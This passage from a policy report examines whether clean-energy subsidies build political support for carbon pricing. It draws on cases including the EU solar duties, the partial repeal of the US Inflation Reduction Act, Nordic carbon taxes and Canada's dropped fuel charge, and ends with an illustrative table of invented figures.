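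Cheap Chinese panels reduce costs for developers and installers, so they do not explain all these failures. Norman (2026), in *SoWiTec announces insolvency due to excessive debt*, reports that SoWiTec, a wind and solar developer, had problems with a supplier as well as debt. Whatever the cause, a company struggling to survive is unlikely to spend much on lobbying for a stricter carbon price.

The wind industry kept more of its factories than the solar industry did, partly because towers and turbine housings are expensive to ship. German wind employment fell by about a fifth between 2016 and 2018, after the government introduced auctions. By 2025 it had reached 172,300, nearly twice the solar figure. The share of the interest-group effect that a country loses when manufacturing moves abroad therefore depends on the technology.

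### What each part of the industry wants

A solar company's place in the supply chain largely determines whether cheap imports help or hurt it. In 2010, German solar panel manufacturers employed about 12,000 people, while firms that made components and production equipment employed about 41,000. The equipment makers sold to Chinese factories, so they had good reason to avoid a trade war. But China set out to make its own machinery, and by 2022 the world's ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all based there.

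The table sets out what each group would be expected to want, from its business alone.

| Group | Effect of cheap imported panels | Effect of a higher carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Panel makers | Lose customers | More demand for panels, but imports meet much of it |
| Makers of production equipment | Gain orders while Chinese factories buy from them | More demand for factories, wherever they are |
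| Developers and installers | Lower costs and more customers | New solar plants become more profitable |
| Owners on a fixed tariff | None | Almost none |

On this reasoning, the developers who stayed have a more direct interest in a carbon price than the panel makers who left. But a factory employs several hundred people in one place and its closure makes the news, while installers are spread across every district and seldom dominate any of them.

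### The European dispute of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 a group of manufacturers led by SolarWorld, a German panel maker, accused Chinese companies of selling panels in Europe below cost and asked the European Commission for import duties. Installers and developers formed an alliance to oppose the duties, because more expensive panels would mean fewer customers. The German government also opposed the duties.

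The Commission imposed the duties anyway in June 2013, at a rate of 11.8% that was due to rise to an average of 47.6% in August. Before the increase, it reached a settlement under which most Chinese suppliers agreed to a minimum price. SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017, while the restrictions were still in force, and the EU let them expire in 2018.

In *Protecting Solar*, Meckling and Hughes (2018) report that most of the European solar industry had opposed the duties. They argue that global supply chains weakened the industry by dividing it. Governments usually depend on companies for information about a policy's effects, but these companies gave conflicting accounts, so the Commission could choose the one that suited its own aims. Meckling and Hughes call this "interest shopping". The subsidies had created a large industry, but the majority that opposed the duties did not prevent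 them.

The American industry split in much the same way. Manufacturers won duties on Chinese panels in 2012 over the objections of installers. Chinese firms then began to supply the US market through Malaysia and Taiwan, and when the government widened the duties, the main solar association sided with the installers. Meckling and Hughes argue more generally in *Global interdependence in clean energy transitions* that governments now face more complicated demands from their own industries.

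### The 2023 vote on solar tariffs

The US House of Representatives voted on the same question in April 2023. President Biden had suspended new tariffs on panels from Southeast Asia that might really have come from Chinese firms, and the House passed a resolution to end the suspension. The political scientist Nathan Mariano analysed the vote in *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper gives the result as 221 to 201, although its party totals imply 202 votes against. The Senate also passed the resolution, but Biden vetoed it.

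Party loyalty explains most of the votes. Republicans generally voted for the tariffs and Democrats against them, but 12 of 206 Democrats and 8 of 217 Republicans voted against their party. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district made a vote for the tariffs more than twice as likely. The number of developers in a district had no significant effect.

If a Democrat with no factory in the district had a 4% chance of supporting the tariffs, one factory would raise it to only somewhat over 8%, and the great majority would still vote with their party. The result for developers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Developers agreed with the Democratic leadership, so they had no reason to make Democrats defect. Their influence could show up only among Republicans, and the eight Republicans who defected are too few to reveal much. Those Republicans did mention local solar businesses when they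 explained their votes, and Mariano doesn't rule out that the businesses mattered.

He also notes that the vote was unusual because there was no clear fossil fuel position on it, and Republicans could support or oppose tariffs on China without seeming to take sides on clean energy. The analysis therefore shows that factories can change a few votes when the parties don't hold firm positions, but not that they can win a vote on emissions. The policy they won votes for would also have made solar power more expensive.

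### Weaker lobbies and cheaper panels

One reading is that Europe's subsidies failed politically because manufacturing, the part of the industry with large workforces and anxious local politicians, ended up in China. Imports also let opponents tell electricity customers that the surcharge was paying for jobs abroad. The coalition that backed Germany's subsidies in 2000 had included solar cell makers and the metalworkers' union. A coalition of installers, developers and roof owners can still protect its payments, as it did in 2026, but it is easier to divide and has fewer workers in any one place.

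The other reading is that the move to China was the most useful result of the subsidies. It made solar power cheap in countries that had never paid a high tariff, an effect Pahle and colleagues called "reverse leakage". A government with no solar lobby can set a stricter target if panels are cheap. If European governments had insisted on local panels from the start, they might have kept more supporters, but each gigawatt would have cost more, and resentment over electricity bills would probably have been worse.

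Both readings can be true. The loss of factories matters most where organised opponents are the main barrier, while the fall in prices matters most where the main barrier is cost. The two effects can also conflict, because a government that protects its panel makers to keep their political support raises the price of panels.

### Attempts to keep factories in Europe

The EU accepted some of that trade-off in its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024. The Act aims for European factories to be able to supply at least 40% of the clean technology the EU needs each year by 2030. It also requires governments to apply criteria other than price in part of their renewable energy auctions, including whether a project relies too heavily on one foreign supplier.

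The results so far are poor, although the auction rules have applied only since the end of 2025. Mass production of panels in Germany ended in the year the Act passed. PV Tech's *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy* reports that the Act's rules effectively bar Chinese panels from some public contracts. But an analyst at the consultancy Rystad expected Europe to have too many Chinese panels "for some time". Buyers had stocked up before China removed an export tax rebate in April, and the European market was shrinking. PV Tech's *SolarPower Europe* reports a new industry initiative to sell European solar products abroad, where they must also compete with cheaper Chinese ones. First Solar has done better in the United States, helped by federal factory subsidies and barriers to Chinese panels.

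Allan and Nahm (2024) argue in *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy* that a government trying to build a whole supply chain has to take an active part in investment decisions, because many firms must expand together. Europe is trying to build one in an industry that has already matured elsewhere. A European panel factory needs silicon wafers, and the IEA expected China's share of wafer production to reach almost 95%.

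The extra cost of making panels in Europe rather than China is no longer very large. The IEA put Chinese production costs 35% below European ones in 2022, so a European panel cost about 54% more to make. If that ratio still held at the 2025 price of 9 cents a watt, European panels would add roughly $490 to the cost of a 10-kilowatt roof system. For 15 gigawatts a year, about what Germany has been installing, the extra cost would be some $730 million. The IEA's estimate of 1,300 manufacturing jobs per gigawatt implies 19,500 jobs, at an extra cost of about $37,000 per job each year. That is less than a quarter of Germany's current solar employment, but the jobs would be concentrated in a few towns whose representatives would notice if they disappeared.

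## The US Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

European subsidies created demand for solar panels, and Chinese factories met most of it. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which US President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, also paid companies to build factories in the United States. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Biden's aides expected much of the money to flow to Republican districts anyway, and hoped those districts' members of Congress would come to defend the law. Less than three years later, a Republican Congress repealed much of it.

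### What the law paid for

The IRA created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Developers of new power plants could choose between a credit for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced and a credit worth 30% of the cost of building it. The IRA extended these existing credits for renewables and, for plants opening from 2025, replaced them with similar credits for any zero-emission source, including nuclear power. A new credit paid manufacturers to make solar, wind and battery parts in the United States. Other credits went to electric car buyers, companies that captured carbon dioxide, and owners of existing nuclear plants.

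Congress did not limit the Act's total cost, which depended on how much companies built. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) cites ten-year estimates from $391 billion to $1.2 trillion.

The law required very little of polluters, apart from a fee on methane emissions from oil and gas operations. The political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd write in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* that the law's designers wanted to avoid a backlash and to strengthen groups that would support more aggressive climate policy later. The 2015 paper on sequencing had recommended a similar approach.

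### The bet on Republican districts

Bharat Ramamurti, one of Biden's economic advisers, said the law's aim was to create "the maximum political constituency for this program" (Olorunnipa, *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*). It would do this by creating jobs, many of them in Republican areas. By August 2024 the White House thought the plan was working. John Podesta, Biden's climate adviser, predicted that the law would last because Republicans knew their constituents were benefiting (*Remarks as Prepared for John Podesta*, 2024).

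The business group E2, which had campaigned against California's Proposition 23, counted 334 major projects that companies had announced since the Inflation Reduction Act passed. The companies promised to invest at least $126 billion and create about 109,000 jobs. Republican districts were due to get about 60% of the projects, 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to Floodlight's *GOP gets 85% of the benefit*.

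These announced investments were plans, and 30% of the announcements gave no dollar amount. Construction had barely begun in some places. Early in Donald Trump's second term, companies had spent only 4% of the $16.46 billion they planned to invest in one Texas district, according to Latitude Media's *Here’s where clean manufacturing dollars are getting spent post-IRA*.

### The forecast and the vote

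Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024, but their House majority was small enough that a few defectors could block a repeal. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy subsidies?*, named 32 House Republicans who might defect. Fourteen had signed a letter in August 2024 asking their leaders to keep the energy credits. Mihan and Fankhauser picked the other 18 by scoring members on their district's clean energy investment, their seat's competitiveness, and their environmental voting record.

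They concluded that a large-scale repeal would be difficult, but they expected Congress to amend the law and warned that party leaders might pressure even the letter's signatories into voting for repeal. In February 2025 a consultant told Semafor that most of the credits would be safe because Republican districts benefited from them (*Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test*).

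Mihan and Fankhauser's own data gave reason for doubt. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment, only two had signed the letter, and 23 of the 25 held seats that analysts rated solidly Republican. A member with a safe seat has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. The Republican with the best environmental record, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, had no clean energy investment in his district.

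In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the credits. Party leaders won some of them over by keeping the credits for biofuels, but 14 repeated their support for the energy credits a week before the vote. On 22 May the House passed its version of the repeal, as part of a much larger budget bill, by 215 to 214, so one more vote against would have defeated it. Thirteen of the 14 voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had meant to support it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Buddy Carter of Georgia voted yes despite seven projects and 4,462 jobs in his district. The 20 districts that stood to gain most from the manufacturing credit had 17 Republican representatives, all of whom voted yes, Olorunnipa reports.

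Local investment may have affected what members said more than how they voted. Of the 38 House Republicans who signed a rival letter calling for full repeal, only 10 had IRA-funded projects in their districts.

The Senate removed some of the harshest cuts and passed the bill on 1 July, with three Republicans voting against it. Two days later the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214, with two Republicans voting no (De Chant 2025, *Final GOP bill kneecaps renewables and hydrogen but lifts nuclear and geothermal*). One of them, Fitzpatrick, objected to the bill's cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans.

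### What Congress cut and what it kept

Wind and solar power and electric cars lost the most, as the table shows.

| Credit | Change in the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar plants | Only for plants that start construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear and geothermal plants, battery storage | Kept in full until the early 2030s |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
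| Carbon capture | Kept, and about 40% higher for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean energy manufacturing | Ends sooner for wind parts and critical minerals; now also covers coal for steelmaking |
| Electric car buyers | Ended in September 2025 |

Congress also barred many companies with ties to China and certain other countries from the surviving credits. Its tax analysts expected the changes to the manufacturing credit to save $48.8 billion between 2026 and 2033, about half of what the credit would otherwise have cost.

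Defenders of the law's strategy point to the parts that survived. Tucker (2026), in *Building Up in 2029*, calls the amount surprising and attributes it to "quiet lobbying from industry and Republican lawmakers". Quiet lobbying leaves little public evidence of who saved which credit, but the surviving credits offer some clues. Biofuel credits help farmers, who have long had influence among Republicans. Carbon capture credits help oil companies, which pump carbon dioxide into old wells to extract more oil, a practice that researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy expect the higher credit to encourage. These groups were powerful before 2022, so their success is poor evidence that the IRA created new supporters.

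The manufacturing credit fits the theory better. Most of the new factories were in Republican districts, and Congress kept about half of the credit's spending rather than abolishing it, even while cutting support for the wind and solar plants that would use many of the factories' products.

The surviving credits may still make clean technology cheaper. Hart argues in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining* that they could reduce global emissions more than the credits Congress ended. Wind and solar are mature, so more American sales would hardly lower their price elsewhere. Advanced nuclear power, new kinds of geothermal power and long-duration storage are still expensive, and early American buyers could lower their costs for other countries, as German buyers did for solar panels.

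### Whom voters credited

Feedback theory predicts that voters will defend a policy only if they notice its benefits and can trace them to the politicians responsible. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested both conditions with three online surveys of 5,026 American adults in 2024. They used postcodes to measure how far each person lived from new wind and solar projects and from new factories that had begun operating. They compared people in the same state, adjusting for differences such as income, party and local unemployment.

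The fifth of respondents living nearest to new projects were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than the fifth living farthest away to say they had seen one, although the result for factories was less certain. They were no more likely to hold Biden responsible. The surveys could have missed a small increase, but they rule out an increase of more than about 7 points.

Two of the surveys also asked their 3,034 respondents who had brought clean energy investment to their state. Governors came first, with 49% calling them "extremely" or "very" responsible, compared with 41% for Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that even Democrats put their governor slightly ahead of the president, by 55% to 53%, while Republicans put theirs ahead by 46% to 31%. Gazmararian and colleagues acknowledge that asking about the state probably favoured governors.

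Voters may have been repeating what they heard. The researchers collected public statements about 327 clean energy factories. Governors commented on a larger share of them than the Biden administration did, by 17 percentage points. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials, perhaps because they needed permits and wanted to stay on good terms with both parties. Biden's officials mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which had some Republican support, more often than the IRA. The researchers suspect that the White House feared turning local projects into partisan causes. If so, its silence may have protected the factories, but it also hid the government's role.

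### The 2024 election and two battery plants

To look for an effect on votes, Bergquist and Shepherd compared people in counties that received clean energy factories under Biden with people in otherwise similar counties that did not. They ran three statistical models on three samples, and every estimate of the effect on support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, was close to zero. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) used a similar comparison and found no consistent reward or punishment in elections for president, Congress or governor. The IRA therefore avoided the kind of backlash that Ontario's wind turbines caused.

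*Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democrats, found that Harris's share of the vote was about 0.11 percentage points higher in a county with the typical four projects than it would otherwise have been, or 55 votes in a county with 50,000 voters. The report also counted infrastructure and computer chip projects.

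To find out why the factories had so little effect, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery plants. The one in Marshall, Michigan, was due to employ 1,700 people. The one in Glendale, Kentucky, a joint venture with a Korean company, was due to employ 5,000, or one job for every 22 people in the county.

Nearly all the interviewees valued the jobs, but few thought the plants depended on federal money. Local leaders gave more credit to the states, which had helped pay for land and infrastructure. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* explains that they also supported subsidies for their own plant rather than for clean energy in general. When asked about a possible repeal, local leaders replied that their plant's funding was already in place, but they were too confident. In December 2025 Ford announced that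 both plants would move away from electric car batteries, and the Kentucky plant laid off about 1,600 workers.

Leaders of the construction and electrical unions did connect the projects with federal policy. Their membership had grown because of the projects, and one leader feared that ending the credits for electric car buyers would kill the industry. But another had trouble convincing his members that Trump would reverse policies that helped them. Construction workers also move from one temporary job to the next, so they tend to be more loyal to their union than to any one factory.

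Opponents were better placed to act than the plants' future workers, many of whom did not yet live nearby. The people who objected to the Michigan site were already local voters, and in August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the plant won seats on the township board by wide margins. There was no similar backlash in Glendale, partly because the state had bought the land decades earlier and the community had no local government to vote out.

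### Support for renewables but not for emissions limits

These studies measured credit and votes rather than support for a policy. Balkir examined policy support using the IRA's bonus for "energy communities", places that had relied on fossil fuels. The bonus raised the investment tax credit from 30% to 40% of a project's cost. A metropolitan area could qualify if enough of its workers had been employed in fossil fuels and its unemployment rate was at or above the national average. Balkir compared counties that qualified with counties that had similar fossil fuel employment but unemployment too low to qualify.

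Counties with the bonus had 33% more renewable capacity, or 11% more after excluding plants that companies had already planned. Residents' support for state renewable quotas rose by 5 percentage points compared with the other counties. Among moderate Republicans, it rose by 10.5 points from about 50%. Construction wages rose by 7%, which may explain part of the increase in support. Because the two groups of counties differed in unemployment, some other economic change could also have contributed.

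Support for limits on carbon emissions and for stricter clean air and water enforcement showed no comparable increase. The subsidies seem to have built support for quotas, which guarantee renewable companies a market, but not for rules that restrict pollution. This result is compatible with the surveys, because people could like the quotas without crediting Biden.

### How hard a test the repeal was

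The partial repeal of the IRA tests whether subsidies create enough political support to survive, which is a weaker claim than that they lead to regulation. If the IRA had survived intact, its beneficiaries might still have had no interest in a carbon price. Its partial repeal is therefore stronger evidence against sequencing than its survival would have been in favour. The evidence applies mainly to the interest-group effect, because a subsidy can make technology cheaper even if Congress later ends it.

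Defenders of the strategy reply that the law had too little time. Germany's feed-in law was seven years old when it survived the 1997 vote, and many IRA factories had not opened by the 2024 election. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that an earlier start would have helped at the two plants they studied. Both states had been trying for decades to attract carmakers to the sites, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant before the IRA passed. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, also suggests that time was not the main problem. Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, only three years after most of its benefits began. Millions of people knew they could lose their insurance, whereas the IRA's money mostly reached voters through private companies.

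Party discipline is a better explanation for why so few Republicans defended the credits. The law had passed with one party's votes, which tends to make a reform less durable, and the repeal was part of a bill containing most of Trump's domestic programme. A Republican who wanted to save a battery factory had to oppose tax cuts and immigration measures too. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticised the bill over Medicaid and energy projects, was attacked repeatedly by Trump, and announced that he would not run again. More Republicans might have defended the credits in a separate vote, as a few Democrats broke with their party over solar tariffs in 2023. But a hostile government can usually decide whether to hold a separate vote, so supporters who can win only that way offer limited protection.

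Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* argues that climate advocates failed to follow their own strategy. They won huge subsidies and then pressed Democrats to regulate, without waiting for the new industries to gain influence. On this view, the United States never really tried subsidies first. However, Trump had campaigned against the subsidies themselves, and it is not clear that fewer regulations would have made him spare them.

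### Investment and federal rules since the repeal

Clean energy and transport investment still reached a record $278 billion in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*, partly because people hurried to buy electric cars before the credit expired. Investment in the third quarter of 2026 was $59 billion, 22% less than a year earlier, according to the Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Spending on electric cars fell by 42% and investment in wind power by 40%, while investment in large solar and storage projects grew by 3%. Spending on new factories dropped to $7 billion, its lowest level since early 2023.

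Factories already under construction have continued to open. The number of solar, wind, battery and electric car factories in operation rose from 305 in early 2025 to 418 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026). The industry has more plants and established workers it can mobilise than when Congress voted, but it faces weaker demand. The United States added about 48 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and forecasts for the early 2030s range from 8 to 52 gigawatts a year, depending mainly on gas prices and the cost of clean technology.

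Federal climate rules have weakened. In early 2025, Congress cancelled the regulations for collecting the methane fee, then postponed the fee itself until 2034. The federal government has also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and revoked California's permission to set stricter rules for cars and trucks.

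## Cheaper technology or stronger interest groups?

A hostile government can take away a clean industry's income, and with it much of the industry's influence, but a fall in the world price of a technology usually lasts. Congress, for example, could end most of the American credits for wind and solar power, but it could not make solar panels expensive again. The choice between buying the cheapest technology and paying extra for local factories therefore depends partly on whether cheaper technology or stronger interest groups matter more. The interviews about EU policy suggested that cheaper technology mattered more, but they covered only one place, where both effects were present.

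### Why the two effects are hard to separate

The same subsidy usually makes technology cheaper and interest groups stronger, so both effects come before any carbon price the country adopts later. Meckling and colleagues cited the two together in explaining how California and the EU overcame political obstacles.

The subsidy and the carbon price may also have a common cause. As with the 2015 evidence, it could be voters' concern about the climate. It could also be national wealth, because rich countries can more easily afford subsidies and higher energy prices.

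The effects also influence each other. If a coal-burning utility stops fighting climate laws because wind power has become cheap, the lower price has changed the balance of interest groups.

A lower world price reaches every country that imports solar panels, while a solar lobby mostly influences its own government. Comparing countries in the same year therefore misses much of the effect of cheaper panels, because countries with and without subsidies can buy the same ones. If the countries with subsidies still adopt stricter limits, the explanation is probably local. It could be their lobbies or experienced installers, but it could also be the wealth or public concern about the environment that led them to subsidize solar.

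### Fifteen countries that priced carbon

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) compares national climate policies across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. It sorts the policies into six sectors and eight types, such as subsidies, regulations, information campaigns and carbon pricing, which makes 48 possible combinations. A country that subsidises both electric cars and home insulation has used two of them.

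Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types of policy. It tended to come seventh of the eight types in two others and fifth in the remaining one. The average gap between a country's earlier policies and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to about 18 years in Canada.

The researchers paired each adopter at random with a country that had no carbon price that year, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, adopters had used about 11 more combinations than the countries they were paired with. The 2015 evidence lacked this comparison because it covered only places that had priced carbon.

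Each extra combination went with about 11% higher odds of having a carbon price before the researchers controlled for wealth, education, corruption and fossil fuel reserves, and about 5% higher odds afterwards. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that some of the link between earlier policies and carbon pricing comes from national characteristics that affect both. But the sample is too small to rule out an effect of earlier policies. Five of the 15 adopters (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK) entered the EU carbon market together, so their decisions were hardly separate.

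Cause and effect could also run the other way. A government that already plans a carbon price may first adopt subsidies and efficiency standards to soften the price's impact. Linsenmeier and his co-authors allow for this possibility. It would still be sequencing, but it would be planned and wouldn't depend on the subsidies winning new supporters.

Counting policies also does not measure lobbying. A small grant programme counts as much as Germany's feed-in tariff, and the data do not include clean energy jobs or political donations. In ten of the 15 countries, regulations such as building codes and efficiency standards tended to come before subsidies, so the data do not show that subsidies came before regulation in general. The study provides much stronger support for the claim that carbon pricing comes late than for the claim that subsidies come first.

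One of its results does fit the cost effect. Recent adopters of carbon pricing had used fewer other policies beforehand than early adopters, after controlling for wealth and fossil fuel reserves. Canada had used far fewer when it priced carbon than France had by 2003. Later adopters could buy technology that other countries' subsidies had made cheap, so they may have needed less preparation. But governments also copy one another, which would produce the same trend.

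### The Nordic countries taxed carbon early

The sample leaves out Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark because the data on their earlier policies were incomplete. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, Norway and Sweden in 1991, and Denmark in 1992. No country had a large solar or wind industry at the time.

Denmark is the weakest counterexample, because it had subsidised wind turbines since the late 1970s and had several manufacturers. The other three had no comparable industry to lobby for a carbon tax. Sweden's government needed the revenue from its carbon tax because the same reform cut income tax. Norway got nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and Sweden got most of its from hydropower and nuclear plants, so a carbon tax had little effect on electricity prices. In those two countries, an important cost barrier was arguably already low before anyone subsidised solar panels.

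These taxes show that countries can adopt carbon pricing without a subsidised clean industry. Such an industry could still help elsewhere, particularly in countries that burn a lot of coal.

The early taxes also differed greatly in strictness. In *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism*, Lilliestam, Eckardt and Bersalli (2025) examined 19 national carbon taxes that started too low to cut emissions much, which they defined as below $25 a tonne in rich countries and $10 elsewhere. Finland's and Denmark's taxes both started below this threshold. Finland's government had described its tax as a way to raise revenue, and it didn't raise the rate to support climate goals as well until 2011. Denmark decided in 2022 to raise its tax above the threshold by 2025, 33 years after the tax began. Sweden's tax started higher, at 250 kronor a tonne (about $40 at the time), and has since risen above 1,000 kronor.

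Thirteen of the 19 taxes served mainly to raise revenue or satisfy international expectations in their first five years. A study that records only whether a country has a carbon price counts these taxes the same as Sweden's.

Some governments deliberately set low carbon taxes and raised them later. Switzerland's parliament cut the proposed rate by two-thirds but agreed to automatic increases if emissions fell too slowly, and the tax passed $25 within two years. By 2023, eight of the 19 countries had followed some version of this approach. It resembles how the EU carbon market developed from a weak start, and it doesn't require a subsidised industry. It can also fail, as in France, which halted its planned increases after the Yellow Vest protests of 2018.

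### A simulation with no lobbying

Another way to isolate the cost effect is to use a model that leaves out politics. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a detailed model of the American energy system to compare subsidies followed by a carbon price with a carbon price from the start. Each path had to produce the same total emissions over time. The table shows the results Peng reports in *What About Emissions?* for a path that cuts emissions by 80% by 2050.

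| Path | Subsidies | Carbon price | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price from the start | None | 2025–2050 | Baseline |
| Quick switch | 2020–2030 | 2035–2050 | 11% higher |
| Slow switch | 2020–2040 | 2045–2050 | Up to 40% higher |
| Interrupted subsidies, slow switch | 2020, then 2030–2040 | 2045–2050 | 67% higher |

If a carbon price imposed from the start had to reach $200 a tonne in 2050, the price that year would have to be $222 with the quick switch, as much as $280 with the slow switch, and $334 with interrupted subsidies.

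Cheaper technology helps reduce the carbon price a country needs, and that price is lower if innovation speeds up. But subsidies do not make oil and gas more expensive, so people keep using a lot of both. Early emissions are therefore higher than under a carbon price, and the country has to make larger cuts later. The carbon price must also be high enough to bring about the most expensive cuts the target requires, and cheap solar panels may do little to lower the cost of those.

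The model contains no voters or lobbyists, and the researchers impose each policy on chosen dates. In her slides *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (2026), Peng lists coalition building as something future models should include. The simulation therefore tests what cheaper technology can achieve by itself. In its results, cheaper technology doesn't remove the need for a strict policy later.

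The model calculates how high a carbon price must be to meet a fixed target, while the sequencing argument is about how high a price a legislature will accept. The model therefore does not show that starting with subsidies is a mistake. Suppose Congress would accept $40 a tonne now, but the target requires $200. Ten years of subsidies are worthwhile if they raise the acceptable price to $222, even though the target has become harder to reach. If they raise it only to $60, the country has a larger clean industry but still misses its target by a wide margin.

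### Swiss voters and earlier benefits

Subsidies can also change voters' opinions, whether or not interest groups lobby them. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a referendum on a stricter climate law. Each voter compared four pairs of hypothetical policy packages and rated every package from 1 (full opposition) to 5 (full support). The packages combined randomly chosen emissions targets, uses for tax revenue, and carbon taxes on fuel, heating, food and flights.

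The researchers also asked whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced what voters did. Switzerland had paid a feed-in tariff since 2009, and its cantons offered varying support for electric cars. They also counted the car charging stations in each voter's municipality. The table shows average ratings for packages with no petrol tax and with the highest, 0.56 francs a litre.

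| Voters | No petrol tax | Highest petrol tax |
|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by earlier policies | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| Influenced by earlier policies | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| No charging stations nearby | 3.16 | 2.86 |
| About 2.6 stations per square kilometre | 2.94 | 2.89 |

Voters who said earlier policies had influenced them were almost as willing to accept a high petrol tax as no tax at all. The result for charging stations is weaker. In places with many stations, support did not fall significantly as the tax rose, but it started lower than elsewhere, so both groups rated the highest tax nearly the same. Charging stations also made no difference to support for carbon taxes across all sectors.

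Montfort and colleagues warn that these are correlations. The survey randomised the taxes, but not people's experience of earlier policies. Someone who already cares about the climate is more likely to buy an electric car, and so to say that a subsidy influenced the decision. They argue that green attitudes should have produced a stronger link on the left, but the link was strongest among right-wing voters. This is somewhat reassuring, but right-wing voters who respond to climate subsidies may be unusual in other ways.

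In the actual vote, 51.6% rejected the proposed law, which would have added at most 12 centimes to a litre of fuel in 2025. Two years later, 59.1% approved a climate law that relied on subsidies. More than a decade of support for clean energy had not persuaded a majority to accept the fuel charge, although it is unknown how much larger the defeat would have been without that support.

### Who passed climate laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York

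Interviews can show which groups got a law passed. For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling (2025) interviewed 32 people about four climate laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York. Democrats had won full control of all three state governments in 2018. The laws' written requirements were strict. New York's law, for example, requires carbon-free electricity by 2040 and net-zero emissions across the economy by 2050.

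Clean energy companies mattered less than environmental groups and trade unions. The companies worked mostly on provisions that affected their own business, such as the details of renewable quotas. Some worried that the Illinois bill's requirements to use union labour and invest in poor communities could raise their costs. This only weakly supports the idea that subsidised companies become the main advocates of stricter regulation. However, 21 of the 32 interviewees came from environmental groups and only a few from the clean energy industry, so the sample may overstate the environmental groups' importance.

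Cheaper renewable energy also divided the opposition. In Illinois, most privately owned coal plants were already going to close for economic reasons by about the dates in the bill, so their owners had less reason to oppose it. In Colorado, the utility Xcel supported limits on power station emissions because the law would compensate it for the transition and help it own new wind and solar plants. National Grid, which had a large gas business, opposed New York's law, while Consolidated Edison, which sold mainly electricity, largely supported it.

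Unions were just as important. The Illinois law saved nuclear plant jobs and set labour standards for renewable projects. But it allowed new gas plants, and its sponsors dropped plans to replace gas heating in buildings. Trachtman and colleagues think the bills would probably have failed against a united fossil fuel lobby.

The cost effect and the interest-group effect were therefore partly the same process. Cheap renewables could change politics without a powerful solar lobby because they gave utilities a reason to switch sides. But passing these laws also required Democrats to win the elections and campaigners to spend years building alliances with the unions.

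### Canada drops its consumer carbon charge

Even a carbon price that passes may not last. Canada's federal fuel charge began at C$20 a tonne in 2019, in provinces without an equivalent, and was due to reach C$170 in 2030. The government returned most of the revenue to households, but the Conservative opposition still built its campaign around a promise to "axe the tax". In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, set the charge to zero from 1 April, although his own party had introduced it. The government kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters.

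Canada had the longest average gap between earlier policies and carbon pricing in the 15-country study, but this long preparation did not protect the charge. A defender of sequencing could answer that Canada had also used relatively few policies beforehand. A study that records only whether a country has a national carbon price would miss the reversal, because the industrial price remained.

Solar panels and batteries became cheaper while the charge was in force, but that did little for someone with a petrol car. Similarly, the Swiss survey found that charging stations affected opinions about fuel taxes but not about carbon taxes in general. Falling technology costs probably build support for a policy only when they give voters a cheaper alternative to what the policy makes more expensive. Cheap solar power can make a limit on power stations easier to accept years before it makes a charge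 on driving popular.

### How a study could separate the effects

A better test would use places where only one of the two effects occurred. The invented figures below show the share of places that adopt strict emissions limits within ten years.

| | Small clean industry | Large clean industry |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive technology | 10% | 15% |
| Cheap technology | 30% | 60% |

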